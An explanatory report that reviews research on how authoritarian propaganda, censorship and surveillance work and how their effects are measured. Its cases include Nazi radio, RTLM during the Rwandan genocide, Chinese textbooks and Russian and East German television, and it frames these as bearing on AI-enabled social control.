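# What the record of authoritarian propaganda suggests about AI-enabled social control

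## How authoritarian rule works and how its effects are measured

Authoritarian rule is government by a person, a party or a military circle that citizens cannot vote out. Historians have long described how such governments keep people obedient. Over the past two decades, economists and political scientists have also tried to measure the effects of these methods, using maps of radio reception, court records and survey experiments. Their results bear on what may happen if AI makes propaganda and surveillance cheap. AI systems can write political messages and sort through recordings, chats and camera images for a small fraction of what human propagandists and informers cost.

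How much AI strengthens a method of control depends largely on what limited that method before. If state broadcasts changed few minds because listeners distrusted the source, a thousand times as many may not change many more. If a secret police force missed plots because nobody had time to read the files, automated reading matters a lot. It is therefore useful to consider the methods separately and to know how reliable the figures for each are.

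### The methods of control

Propaganda here means communication that a ruler or state uses to try to shape what people believe, what they think others believe, or what they do. This is broader than the everyday meaning. The research review *Authoritarian Propaganda* (Huang and Chen 2026) argues that older definitions covered only attempts to persuade, and proposes one that includes influence "through the content or the act of the communication".

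Propaganda can work by persuasion, when people hear a claim and come to believe it. Huang and Chen give the example of a reform of the Chinese high school curriculum between 2004 and 2010, after which students who had studied the new material held more favourable views of how China is governed. Propaganda can also work by signalling. A government that covers every street in slogans and makes its officials recite them shows that it commands staff and discipline, and citizens can draw that conclusion even if they find the slogans ridiculous. Researchers call such crude, plainly biased messaging hard propaganda.

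Censorship means blocking, deleting or burying information, or making it troublesome to reach. The Nazi government, for instance, prosecuted people for listening to foreign radio, as Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, recount. Surveillance is the collection of information about identifiable people in order to influence, deter or punish them. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, did it with informers. Repression is punishment or physical prevention of opposition, such as the arrest of Communist leaders in Germany after the Reichstag fire of February 1933. Co-optation is the purchase of support or acquiescence with jobs, money, services or a share in power. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has long courted city dwellers with better access to jobs, credit and welfare benefits, according to Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in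 *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*

In practice the methods depend on one another. A ban on foreign radio cannot be enforced unless somebody reports the listeners and somebody else punishes them. The Nazi Party had "wireless wardens" in towns and villages who did the reporting. Because the methods work together, it is hard to attribute an outcome to one of them alone, and this problem affects every study of propaganda in a country that also has a secret police.

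### Why opinion is hard to measure under dictatorship

Asking people what they think is an unreliable way to find out whether propaganda works under a dictatorship, because some of them will lie. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for hiding one's real political opinion in public for fear of the consequences. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he observed that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. Elections are no better a guide. Adena and colleagues dismiss the results of the three parliamentary elections that the Nazis held after consolidating power as uninformative about the Nazis' real support.

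Fear does not distort every answer, though. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) sets out four conditions that must all hold before a respondent gives a distorted answer. The respondent has some person or organisation in mind, thinks it could learn or guess the answer, believes it prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving another. A Russian pensioner who believes that the pollster's tablet is anonymous may speak freely about the president, while a Chinese office worker filling in an online form may assume that the police can read it. This implies that the better a state gets at surveillance, the less researchers, and presumably the state itself, can rely on citizens' answers to direct questions.

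Researchers usually get round this problem with a list experiment. They split a sample at random into two groups and show one a list of harmless items and the other the same list plus the sensitive item. Everyone reports only how many items they agree with, not which ones. The count doesn't normally reveal an individual's view, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive item. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports a list experiment run in Russia in January 2015. Respondents shown a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while those whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when asked directly. This five-point gap was too small to distinguish from chance, so there was little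 sign that people lied when asked directly.

In China the gap is far larger. Carter and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 more that November. Support for the Communist Party exceeded 90% when they asked directly, but was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments, depending on the question. Carter and colleagues treat even these lower figures as an upper bound, since some respondents may have worried about online surveillance even in the list format.

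Evidence from Russia gives reason to doubt that bound. When Frye and colleagues repeated their work in 2020 and 2021, the lists put Putin's support 9 to 23 percentage points below the direct answers. They also ran the exercise on figures about whom Russians have no evident reason to lie. In March 2021, 56% said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, but the list estimate was 34%. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, which could produce a gap like Putin's without widespread concealment. Support for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, which a cautious Russian might have hidden, was about the same by both methods in two of three comparisons. Frye and colleagues tentatively conclude that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls indicated.

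Undercounting could also account for part of the Chinese gap. It cannot account for another of Carter and colleagues' results, in which the list experiment gave a higher figure than the direct question. Asked directly, 8% of those unwilling to protest, or about 5% of the whole sample, gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Careless answering could also produce a higher figure. People who pick a number at random will on average give a count half a point higher for four items than for three, which pulls every estimate towards 50% and so raises low ones. But Carter and colleagues found that excluding inattentive respondents made no substantive difference.

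Direct polls in China very probably overstate support, though by how much is uncertain. They may still be right about what the majority thinks. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, also found overreporting when they used list experiments, yet concluded that most people trust the central government. Across 21 studies of authoritarian regimes, direct questions overstated support by 14.2 percentage points on average, with wide variation between studies, according to the *Errata* to Blair and colleagues' article. List experiments keep individual answers anonymous, but this makes their estimates less precise. By the same corrected figures, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is more accurate than a direct question only if lying shifts the direct result by more than 5.6 points.

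### Letting the terrain choose the audience

Even honest answers would not show how propaganda affects people, because people choose what to listen to. Suppose regular listeners to state radio support the government more than other people do. The broadcasts may have persuaded them, or they may listen because they already supported the government.

In a natural experiment, something outside people's control sorts them into groups almost as a lottery would. Hills can do this for broadcasting. Software can predict the signal strength in every village from the location and power of each transmitter, and two villages at the same distance from a mast may differ in reception only because a ridge stands in front of one of them. Researchers then compare what people did in places with good and bad reception. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) applied this approach to the Rwandan genocide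 of 1994, when the radio station RTLM was calling on the Hutu majority to exterminate the Tutsi minority. The paper credits the economist Benjamin Olken with first using a similar approach in 2009. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated how much of each village could receive RTLM and compared this with the number of villagers whom courts later prosecuted for genocide crimes. Villages with more coverage had more participation in the violence. Adena and colleagues used a similar signal model to study Nazi radio. Both studies measure what people did, such as killing or voting while elections were still competitive, which avoids the trouble with surveys.

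The method is valid only if terrain affects the outcome solely through the broadcast. Hills also affect where roads run, how people farm and how far a village lies from the nearest town, and any of these might influence violence or voting. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure. They cannot prove that none remain, but they can test for signs of them. Yanagizawa-Drott tested reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, and found no effect on violence. If villages with good reception had been more violent for some unrelated reason, good reception of that station should also have been associated with violence. Adena and colleagues checked whether radio appeared to affect outcomes from before it carried political news, and found that it did not. They also found that radio's apparent effect on the Nazi vote changed direction when the network switched from anti-Nazi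 to pro-Nazi messages in January 1933, which a hidden difference between districts would be unlikely to cause.

Some limits remain when the assumption holds. Reception data show where people could listen, but researchers must estimate who did. If they misjudge who owned a set or listened at a neighbour's, they will misjudge the effect of listening. People also talk and travel, so a broadcast can affect places without reception. In Rwanda the broadcasts raised militia violence in villages near those with reception, so comparing places with and without a signal would have understated the station's effect. The method also measures the effect of a broadcast as a whole and cannot separate the effects of its different messages. RTLM spread hatred of Tutsis, but it also made clear that the authorities would not punish people who killed them. A listener who acted on that information had learned something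 true about the state's intentions and may not have changed any other belief.

### The persuasion rate

Studies of this kind produce effects that are hard to compare. A two-point shift in the vote is unimpressive if everybody was listening and remarkable if hardly anybody was. The persuasion rate puts them on one scale. It is the share of people not already in agreement who change their behaviour because they received a message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, give the formula:

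f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T stands for the places with more access to the message and C for those with less. In each, y is the share of people who show the behaviour and e is the share exposed to the message. The term y0 is the share who would have shown the behaviour without the message.

Suppose a ruling party broadcasts on the radio before an election. In towns with a strong signal, 60% of people listen and 43% vote for the party. In towns with a weak signal, 20% listen and 41% vote for it. A 40-point difference in listening therefore goes with a two-point difference in the vote, or five extra votes per hundred extra listeners. But some of those hundred would have voted for the party anyway. Every town has some listeners, so the party's vote share without any radio, y0, has to be calculated. At the same rate, the 20% who listen in weak-signal towns add one point to the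 party's share, so y0 is 40%. That leaves 60 people in each hundred to persuade, and the broadcasts persuaded five of them. The persuasion rate is 5/60, or about 8%.

Two American cases show why the adjustment matters. In the 2000 presidential election, the Republican vote share was only about 0.4 percentage points higher in towns whose cable systems carried Fox News, the conservative channel. Free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* raised the Democratic share in a Virginia election by 11.2 points among those who got them. Once DellaVigna and Gentzkow allow for how few people in the cable towns took up Fox News, the persuasion rates are much closer, at 11.6% for Fox News and 20% for the *Post*. For a less political comparison, they report that a card reminding people to register to vote had a persuasion rate of 13.4% in a 1920s experiment.

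Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the formula does not, in general, give the persuasion rate of any actual group of people. Its first fraction describes people who listen only because the signal reaches them, while its final term describes the whole population, including devoted supporters who would find a way to listen regardless and opponents who never would. This mismatch does not matter if everyone is equally persuadable and exposure is random. Otherwise the result mixes the two groups and, according to the paper's published abstract, often overstates the true rate.

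Jun and Lee offer a more cautious calculation that gives a range. It assumes that access is as good as random, that better access makes nobody less likely to listen, and that the message turns nobody against what it promotes. For the invented election, it puts the rate for the whole population only somewhere between 3% and 78%. The usual calculation gives a single figure, 8%, because it assumes that people are alike. The assumption that the message turns nobody away is also a strong one for propaganda, since a message that won some listeners and repelled as many others would produce the same vote totals as one that had no effect. Persuasion rates are useful for rough comparisons, but small differences between them should carry little weight.

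### Why protest does not follow opinion

Unlike someone voting in a polling booth, a person who protests alone against an authoritarian government risks prison. The danger falls as the crowd grows, so each person's decision to protest depends on what others do. The number of people who protest is therefore not a reliable measure of how many oppose the government.

In the standard account, Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), a person's protest threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. At that point, the benefits of joining, as the person sees them, begin to outweigh the drawbacks, so the threshold reflects fear and circumstances as well as conviction. Two people with identical views of the government can have very different thresholds if only one of them has children and a state job.

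In a simple example, ten people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a threshold is the number of other protesters a person must see before joining. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the protest would end with one participant, because nobody would join a lone protester. If the person with threshold 0 were missing from the original group, nobody would protest, even though the other nine would all have joined had that person been there to start.

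Neither change altered anybody's opinion of the regime. A slightly stiffer penalty could have produced the higher threshold, and an arrest the night before could have removed the instigator. A poll that everyone answered honestly would have found the same views in the square each time, and no persuasion rate would help predict which of the three outcomes would occur. Granovetter, using a crowd of a hundred, pointed out that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, even though the crowds differed only in one person's threshold.

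In general, if a share r of people is protesting now, the share protesting at the next step will be F(r), the share whose threshold is r or lower. The protest stops growing when F(r) equals r, so how large it gets depends on whether there is a gap in the sequence of thresholds, and where.

Kuran's account of revolution combines this with preference falsification, in which people hide their views. This makes the opposition look smaller than it is, which keeps others hiding theirs. People also dislike hiding their views, as Kuran explained in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, so they want to stop as soon as it looks safe. A government that seems unshakeable can then lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. On this view, revolutions inevitably surprise both the ruler and the opposition, because neither can see the thresholds beforehand.

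The example of the ten-person square exaggerates how fragile protest is, because its members follow their thresholds exactly and real people are erratic. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reworked Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is present. Someone who would normally wait for two others to protest will occasionally join after seeing one, which can keep the protest growing even if nobody has a threshold of one.

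## When state propaganda changed minds

Some of the clearest evidence that state propaganda can change political behaviour comes from German radio between 1928 and 1938. The network first avoided politics, then supported a democratic government, and then supported Hitler. Adena and colleagues compared political behaviour in places with good and bad reception at each stage. Other researchers have looked for similar effects of propaganda during the Rwandan genocide, in Chinese and German schools, and on Russian television. Most of the effects they found are modest, and in some cases people may have acted differently without changing their minds.

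### German radio and the Nazi vote

Until 1929 German radio broadcast concerts, lectures and weather reports, and it carried no campaign material in the 1928 election. Then the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's First World War reparations. The government responded by broadcasting political news and speeches slanted in its own favour. In the campaign for the election of September 1930 it gave airtime to every major party except the Nazis and the Communists. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis kept every party off the air except their own and a coalition partner. Hitler, who had never spoken on the radio before, spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

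For each of these elections, Adena and colleagues compared the change in the Nazi vote since the previous election across more than 900 districts. In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, up from 2.6% in 1928. The estimates imply that they would have won 22.3% without radio, so the government's broadcasts reduced their share by about 4.1 percentage points. In March 1933 they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The 2.9-point difference is roughly a quarter of what the party had gained since November. Because the hostile broadcasts stopped when the friendly ones began, the effect of Nazi propaganda can't be separated from the effect of silencing the party's opponents.

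Adena and colleagues put the persuasion rate at 36.8% for the government's 1930 message against voting for extremists, and at 9.8% for the Nazi message in 1933. They suggest that the Nazi campaign did worse because it was shorter and targeted poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. They also warn that it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, since they can stay at home.

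How the persuasion rate is calculated probably matters as much. The 1930 rate is a share of only those people who would otherwise have voted for an extremist party, perhaps a third of voters, while the 1933 rate is a share of everyone who would not otherwise have voted Nazi, well over half. An extra radio subscription per hundred households lowered the Nazi vote by about 0.22 points in 1930 and raised it by about 0.13 points in 1933. By that measure, the government's radio in 1930 was less than twice as effective as Hitler's in 1933, rather than nearly four times as effective.

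The study's main weakness is that much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception, so the comparison also relies on distance from the transmitters, which stood in or near big cities. Adena and colleagues adjust for population and for distance to the nearest large city. These adjustments and the reversal in 1933 make the direction of the effects fairly secure, but the exact totals are less certain. They are estimates for a Germany without any radio, whereas even the least connected district in 1931 had more than four subscriptions per hundred households. The persuasion rates also depend on an assumption that four voters listened to each subscribed set.

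### Party members and denunciations

In 1932 radio reception was not significantly related to the number of people joining the Nazi Party. Between February and May 1933 more people joined where reception was better, and Adena and colleagues calculate that radio accounted for 58% of the new members in the first months of Nazi broadcasting. These people may have joined without being converted. A civil servant who kept hearing Hitler on the air, for example, might have concluded that the Nazis were there to stay and that a party card would be useful.

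For the later 1930s, the study measures popular anti-Semitism by the number of open letters each city's residents sent to *Der Stürmer*, a virulently anti-Semitic newspaper, and the number of Jews the authorities deported from the city before 1942. Deportation became systematic in 1942. Until then it depended heavily on local hostility, because most of the secret police's cases against Jews began with a denunciation by a local resident. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength was associated with 22% more letters and 21% more deportations, from an average of 11.7 people per city. Signal strength had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues during the pogrom of November 1938, probably because party officials organised them.

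The effect of Nazi radio varied widely between cities. During the Black Death of the fourteenth century, people in many German towns murdered their Jewish neighbours, whom they blamed for the plague. Earlier research had found that these towns were still more anti-Semitic than others in the twentieth century. In cities with a medieval pogrom, the effect of Nazi radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, the same increase in signal strength went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

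Adena and colleagues use this reversal to argue that the broadcasts changed what people believed. Propaganda can encourage persecution without convincing anyone, by letting people who already hate a minority know that nobody will punish them for acting on it. But that would either increase persecution or leave it unchanged, not reduce it. The drop in tolerant cities suggests that listeners there heard claims they knew to be false, thought worse of the regime, and became less willing to cooperate or even hid Jews.

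This is good evidence that opinions moved in the tolerant cities. It is weaker evidence about the hostile ones, where the broadcasts could have increased hatred, signalled that violence would go unpunished, or both. Adena and colleagues claim only that persuasion explains part of the effect. The reversal also appears mainly when earlier anti-Semitism is measured by medieval pogroms. When they used votes for an extreme nationalist party in 1924 instead, radio typically had no effect in the least receptive quarter of places, rather than a negative one.

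### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Courts in Rwanda prosecuted about 510,000 people for violent crimes committed during the 1994 genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 of them, or 10%, to the radio station RTLM. The number of participants was 62% to 69% higher in a village with full reception than in one with none, but few villages had close to full reception.

The station seems to have had its largest effect on the militias, accounting for an estimated 29% of participation in organised militia violence, compared with 6.5% of participation by people acting outside the militias. Of the roughly 22,000 additional participants in militia violence, about 16,000 joined because broadcasts reached other villages nearby. This fits later interviews with killers, some of whom described militiamen arriving from neighbouring hills to lead large attacks and press the locals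 to take part.

Danning (2018) makes the sharpest criticism of the estimate in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, pointing out that Yanagizawa-Drott had data on reception but none on audiences. People in the region carried radios into the fields, listened in bars and gathered where the signal was good. One militiaman spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell his neighbours what he had heard. If people in villages with poor reception heard the station anyway, the reception map exaggerates the differences in listening between villages.

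Errors of this kind would normally make an effect look smaller than it was. They could create a false effect only if they were related to violence for some other reason. Danning suggests that the errors might not be random, because terrain affected whether families lived in valley bottoms, where reception was poor, but offers no evidence that this inflated the result.

Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. The test measures how often a statistical model correctly identifies which of two randomly chosen villages had more participants. Yanagizawa-Drott's model was right 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without them. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the size claimed. A typical difference in reception changed participation by only 12% or 13%, and an effect that small can be hard to detect among the many other reasons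 why villages differed. Danning worked for a free-speech organisation, the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, but accepted in a summary for its website, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, that some broadcasts told killers where to find victims.

The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, whose work Danning cites, found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared communes, which are much larger than villages. But differences between communes could hide an effect. Coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and where the rebels who eventually stopped the genocide were advancing. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same commune to avoid this problem.

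Perpetrators said radio played a small role. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus reports a 2002 survey of 210 convicted killers in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most had joined after being recruited face to face, usually by an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. Straus also notes that most of the killing was over by early May, while the most extreme recorded broadcasts mostly date from mid-May onwards, although few recordings survive from the first month.

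These findings refute the common belief that the population killed on instructions from the radio. They are compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that 90% of participants would have taken part without RTLM. In Straus's survey, 15% said that radio led them to join. Those people tended to have committed more violence and to have led others, as one would expect if the station worked mainly through militias.

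### Schools

Schools give a state years of access to people whose political opinions are still forming. In the best-known study of their effect in a present-day dictatorship, Cantoni and colleagues (2017) found that a Chinese curriculum reform made students think better of how their country is governed. Provinces introduced the reform in different years, so students of almost the same age had studied different textbooks. Huang and Chen recount that students who had the new books were also more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and free markets, and knew more about China's political institutions. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that this knowledge, as well as the ideology, may have changed opinions.

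The survey covered students at Peking University, one of China's most selective universities, so the results may not apply to other young people. The evidence was mixed on whether the curriculum changed behaviour as well as attitudes. Huang and Chen also cite Kennedy (2009), who found that educated Chinese people support the political system more than others do, but that the most educated are more resistant to its messages. Schooling exposes people to the state's arguments, but enough of it may also help them find fault with those arguments.

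The effects of Nazi indoctrination lasted for half a century. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans born at different times. Committed anti-Semites were two to three times as common among those who grew up under the Nazis as in the population as a whole. The increase was greatest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of schooling, because the same children also went through the Hitler Youth, heard Nazi radio and lived through the war. But it does show that views acquired under a dictatorship can outlive it by decades, at least when children hear the same message from every source.

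### Russian television

During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only one national television channel was independent of the government, and some areas could not receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared the vote in areas with and without the channel and estimated that it cut the government party's share by 8.9 percentage points. Adena and colleagues cite a 65% persuasion rate for the channel's message not to vote for that party. The rate is so high partly because it counts only people who would otherwise have supported the party, a minority of voters.

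This channel did not broadcast state propaganda, but the case helps explain when state propaganda works. Viewers in areas without the channel had only channels that favoured the government, and many more of them voted for its party. As in Germany, much of what a government gains from controlling the media may come from having no one to contradict it. The main weakness of this evidence is again that the two groups of areas may have differed in other ways.

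Rozenas and Stukal (2019) analysed daily news reports from Russia's largest state television network under Vladimir Putin. They found that the network reported bad economic news but blamed it on foreign events and other outside forces, while crediting good news to Russia's own leaders. The tactic makes sense because viewers know from their own shopping and wages that times are hard, but few can judge whether the cause is a fall in world oil prices or a mistake by their government. Rozenas and Stukal measured only what the network broadcast, not whether viewers accepted its explanations, so their study is evidence of a plausible technique rather than of successful persuasion.

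### Comparing the effects

Only three of these cases have a published persuasion rate. The Rwandan study has no figures for listening, and even radio ownership is uncertain. Straus cites United Nations statistics that put it below 10% of the population, while the 1991 census that Yanagizawa-Drott used gives 34% of households. The school studies measured pupils' opinions on many questions rather than whether they took a particular action.

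| Case | Message | Estimated effect | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German radio, September 1930 (Adena and colleagues) | Do not vote for extremist parties | Nazi vote 4.1 points lower | 36.8% |
| German radio, March 1933 (Adena and colleagues) | Vote for the Nazis | Nazi vote 2.9 points higher | 9.8% |
| Independent Russian television, 1999 (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya) | Do not vote for the government party | Government party's vote 8.9 points lower | 65% |
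| RTLM in Rwanda, 1994 (Yanagizawa-Drott) | Take part in killing Tutsi | About 10% of participants | No listening data |

Only one of the three rates is for a dictator's propaganda, and it is the lowest. Hitler's first radio campaign had a persuasion rate of 9.8%, close to the 11.6% that DellaVigna and Gentzkow give for Fox News in the 2000 American election. The two higher rates are for messages against a party, which have fewer people to persuade.

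### What the successful cases had in common

Propaganda worked best on people who already half agreed with it. The strongest evidence comes from the German cities with a history of pogroms, and Voigtländer and Voth found the same pattern in schooling. Danning cites a similar result from the United States, where the spread of broadband internet increased racial hate crimes only in areas that were already more racist. In 1930, the German government did turn people away from the Nazis, a party they were inclined to support, but most of them were probably still undecided. The Nazi share of the vote had risen sevenfold in two years, so most had little history of voting for the party.

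Young people seem to be easier to influence. The evidence on schools suggests this, and younger prisoners in Straus's survey were more likely to say that radio had incited them. It is hard to know how much of this is due to age itself, because pupils also have to attend school and repeat what the textbook says to pass.

Rival sources of information weakened propaganda wherever researchers could observe them. In Rwanda, the effect of RTLM was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes this to literacy, since people who could read had access to dozens of independent newspapers, many of them less extreme. Most Rwandans had only the radio, where RTLM's competitor, the government's older station, was weak. On the morning after the president's assassination, which set off the genocide, that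 station apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported the news.

Propaganda was also more persuasive when listeners could not check it. A Rwandan villager could not verify RTLM's reports of rebel atrocities elsewhere in the country, just as a Russian viewer cannot easily test an explanation of inflation. By contrast, Germans who had lived peacefully beside Jewish neighbours could compare antisemitic broadcasts with their own experience, which may be why the broadcasts repelled them.

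Several of the messages blamed someone for a hardship people were already suffering. Nazi radio had about twice its average effect on denunciations and letters in places where land ownership had been much more unequal, and Adena and colleagues suggest that people there were more anxious during the economic crisis. Propaganda can evidently work without blame, since the Chinese textbooks changed opinions largely by praising and explaining the country's institutions. These conditions tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from a handful of cases how much each contributed.

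### Changed beliefs and permission to act

People in a polling booth can vote as they like, so the changes in the German vote are fairly good evidence that radio altered what people wanted. The same goes for the survey answers elderly Germans gave fifty years after the Nazi state ended. Whether people denounce a neighbour or join a massacre, however, depends on what they expect to happen to them as well as on what they believe.

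In Rwanda those expectations changed abruptly. RTLM promised Hutu impunity for killing and let them know they could keep what they took from Tutsi. It also threatened Hutu who refused to take part, and soldiers and militias did kill thousands who opposed the genocide. One killer recalled that the work was more productive than farming and that the tax collectors left them alone. Among Straus's respondents, those who said radio had incited them mentioned its labels for Tutsi, but also said it had told them what the authorities wanted.

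The pattern of militia violence supports the same conclusion. Violence hardly rose with reception while only a small part of a village could hear RTLM, then rose steeply once coverage passed a certain level. Such a jump would be expected if people were more willing to join when they knew that many others had heard the same message, as in Granovetter's model of crowds. If the broadcasts had only converted listeners one at a time, violence should have risen more steadily. However, the estimates are imprecise, and Yanagizawa-Drott does not claim to separate the two mechanisms.

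A broadcaster that wants to change beliefs has to be convincing, but one that gives permission for violence has to be known to speak for whoever controls the police and the army. RTLM had been spreading hatred of Tutsi since 1993, but it could credibly promise impunity only after its backers seized the government in April 1994.

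## When propaganda failed or backfired

Most state broadcasters have less influence over their audiences than RTLM had in April 1994. Their audiences know that the government controls them and expect them to praise it whatever happens. Some people stop watching, while others watch without believing the news, or believe it only because they already agreed with it. In several well-documented cases, part of the audience turned against the message, as listeners to Nazi radio apparently did in German cities with a history of tolerance. These failures have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another. For instance, popular comedies can bring viewers back to a state channel without making them trust its news.

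### How a sceptical viewer reasons

Suppose a viewer gives even odds that the country's ruler is competent. State television always praises a competent ruler, and it praises an incompetent one with probability b. The viewer knows this and then hears praise. Among 200 imaginary rulers, half of them competent, television would praise all 100 competent ones and 100b of the others. The viewer's belief that the ruler is competent should therefore be

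100 / (100 + 100b) = 1 / (1 + b)

Let b be the probability that state television praises an incompetent ruler, and assume it always praises a competent one. If b is 0, praise proves that the ruler is competent. If b is 0.5, praise raises a viewer's belief that the ruler is competent from 50% to 67%. If b is 1, television praises every ruler and the belief stays at 50%. These figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Gehlbach and Sonin (2008) use a more general version in *Government Control of the Media*, which presents a mathematical model of state television.

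Slanted praise cannot improve viewers' opinions on average. With b at 0.5, television praises 150 of the 200 rulers, and viewers put the chance that each of these is competent at 67%. In the other 50 cases, television doesn't praise the ruler, so viewers know that the ruler is incompetent. The average belief across all 200 is still 50%. The government can still gain if people will do what it wants once they are fairly confident that the ruler is competent, because they will now be 67% sure in three out of four cases.

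If a station has one fixed line, someone who has heard it praise the ruler once learns nothing more from hearing it again. But if stations decided independently what to say, with b at 0.5 for each, praise from two of them would raise belief to 80%, and praise from five to 97%. A government may therefore gain more by making its messages look like the views of many unconnected people than by adding channels, as long as nobody finds out that the messages come from the government.

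All this assumes that viewers know how biased the station is. Gehlbach and Sonin think this is reasonable for broadcasting, where an editorial line is hard to hide. At one Kremlin-controlled radio station, journalists had instructions to make half of their stories about Russia positive, which regular listeners would presumably notice. Viewers who underestimate the bias will trust the station's praise too much. If television praises 90% of incompetent rulers, a viewer who thinks the figure is 30% will end up 77% sure that the ruler is competent, instead of 53%.

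### Audiences that leave

In Gehlbach and Sonin's model, watching the news takes time, so people watch only if it helps them decide something. The more slanted the news is, the less it helps. One of their examples is deciding whether to attend a state-sponsored rally, which people would rather skip unless the government can punish those who stay away.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people think there is a 30% chance that the government is strong enough to punish them. If it is, going to the rally is worth three times the trouble, and if it isn't, going is worth nothing. On average, going is worth only 0.9 times the trouble, so without any news they stay at home. Suppose also that 100 people would watch honest television. It would report a strong government 30% of the time, and they would go only then, so the average turnout would be 30.

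Now suppose that television also reports a strong government in 21% of the cases when the government is weak. Its reports then bring viewers out 45% of the time, but they are less useful, so the audience falls to 75. Average turnout is 34, which is the most the government can achieve and only four more than with honest reporting. With any more bias, the government would lose more turnout from departing viewers than it gained, and once television misreports about 86% of the cases when the government is weak, nobody watches.

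Losing viewers also reduces advertising income. The model therefore predicts less bias where the advertising market is large, although a large market also gives the government more reason to seize private stations and keep the income.

Russian television has lost viewers much as the model would predict. In the mid-2010s, 87% of Russians named television among their main sources of news, but by 2020–2021 only 63% to 65% did, according to the analysis website Re: Russia. The share who considered it the most trustworthy source fell from 63% in 2015 to 38% in autumn 2024. *The kremlin Is Losing Its Main Propaganda Outlet* (2026), from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, reports that a third of Russians did not watch television at all by early 2026, up from 18% in the first half of 2022. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in reporting a decline, but the trend agrees with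 the earlier polls.

The internet has drawn people away from television in many countries, so bias may not be the main reason Russians are watching less of it. Re: Russia argues that the Russian decline is unusually steep. Only about 20% of Russians aged 18 to 45 use television as a source of information, compared with about 60% of younger Europeans, a gap the site attributes to programmes designed for pensioners. People who stop watching television may also encounter the same propaganda online.

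A government can weaken the limit that Gehlbach and Sonin describe by offering people something other than political news. *Demand for Online News under Government Control* used detailed browsing records to explain why Russians read state-owned news sites. The average reader disliked the pro-government slant but kept coming back, mainly because other websites linked to these sites and because they covered plenty of news unrelated to the government.

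### West German television in East Germany

A government can lose its audience to a hostile broadcaster without much harm. By the 1980s, 85% to 90% of East Germans regularly watched West German television, which carried entertainment and critical reports on their country. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that West German television had made young East Germans more supportive of their regime, although scholars and Western officials widely believed that it undermined communist rule.

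An East German research institute surveyed 3,564 people, mostly in their teens and twenties, between November 1988 and February 1989, finishing less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Respondents filled in unmarked forms and put them in a sealed urn. Distance and terrain cut most of the Dresden district off from Western broadcasts. There, 64% of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2% in the seven other districts surveyed.

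East Germans who watched West German television expressed about as much support for the regime as those who did not. But discontented people were probably keener to watch, which would hide any positive effect. Kern and Hainmueller used differences in reception to correct for this. They found that watching raised agreement with three statements of support, such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany", by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, an increase they put at 11% to 15%.

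The most likely explanation is that Western entertainment made a dull life more bearable. Watching raised people's satisfaction with their leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It may also have lowered their opinion of West Germany by showing them crime and unemployment, but this effect was less than half as large and could be due to chance.

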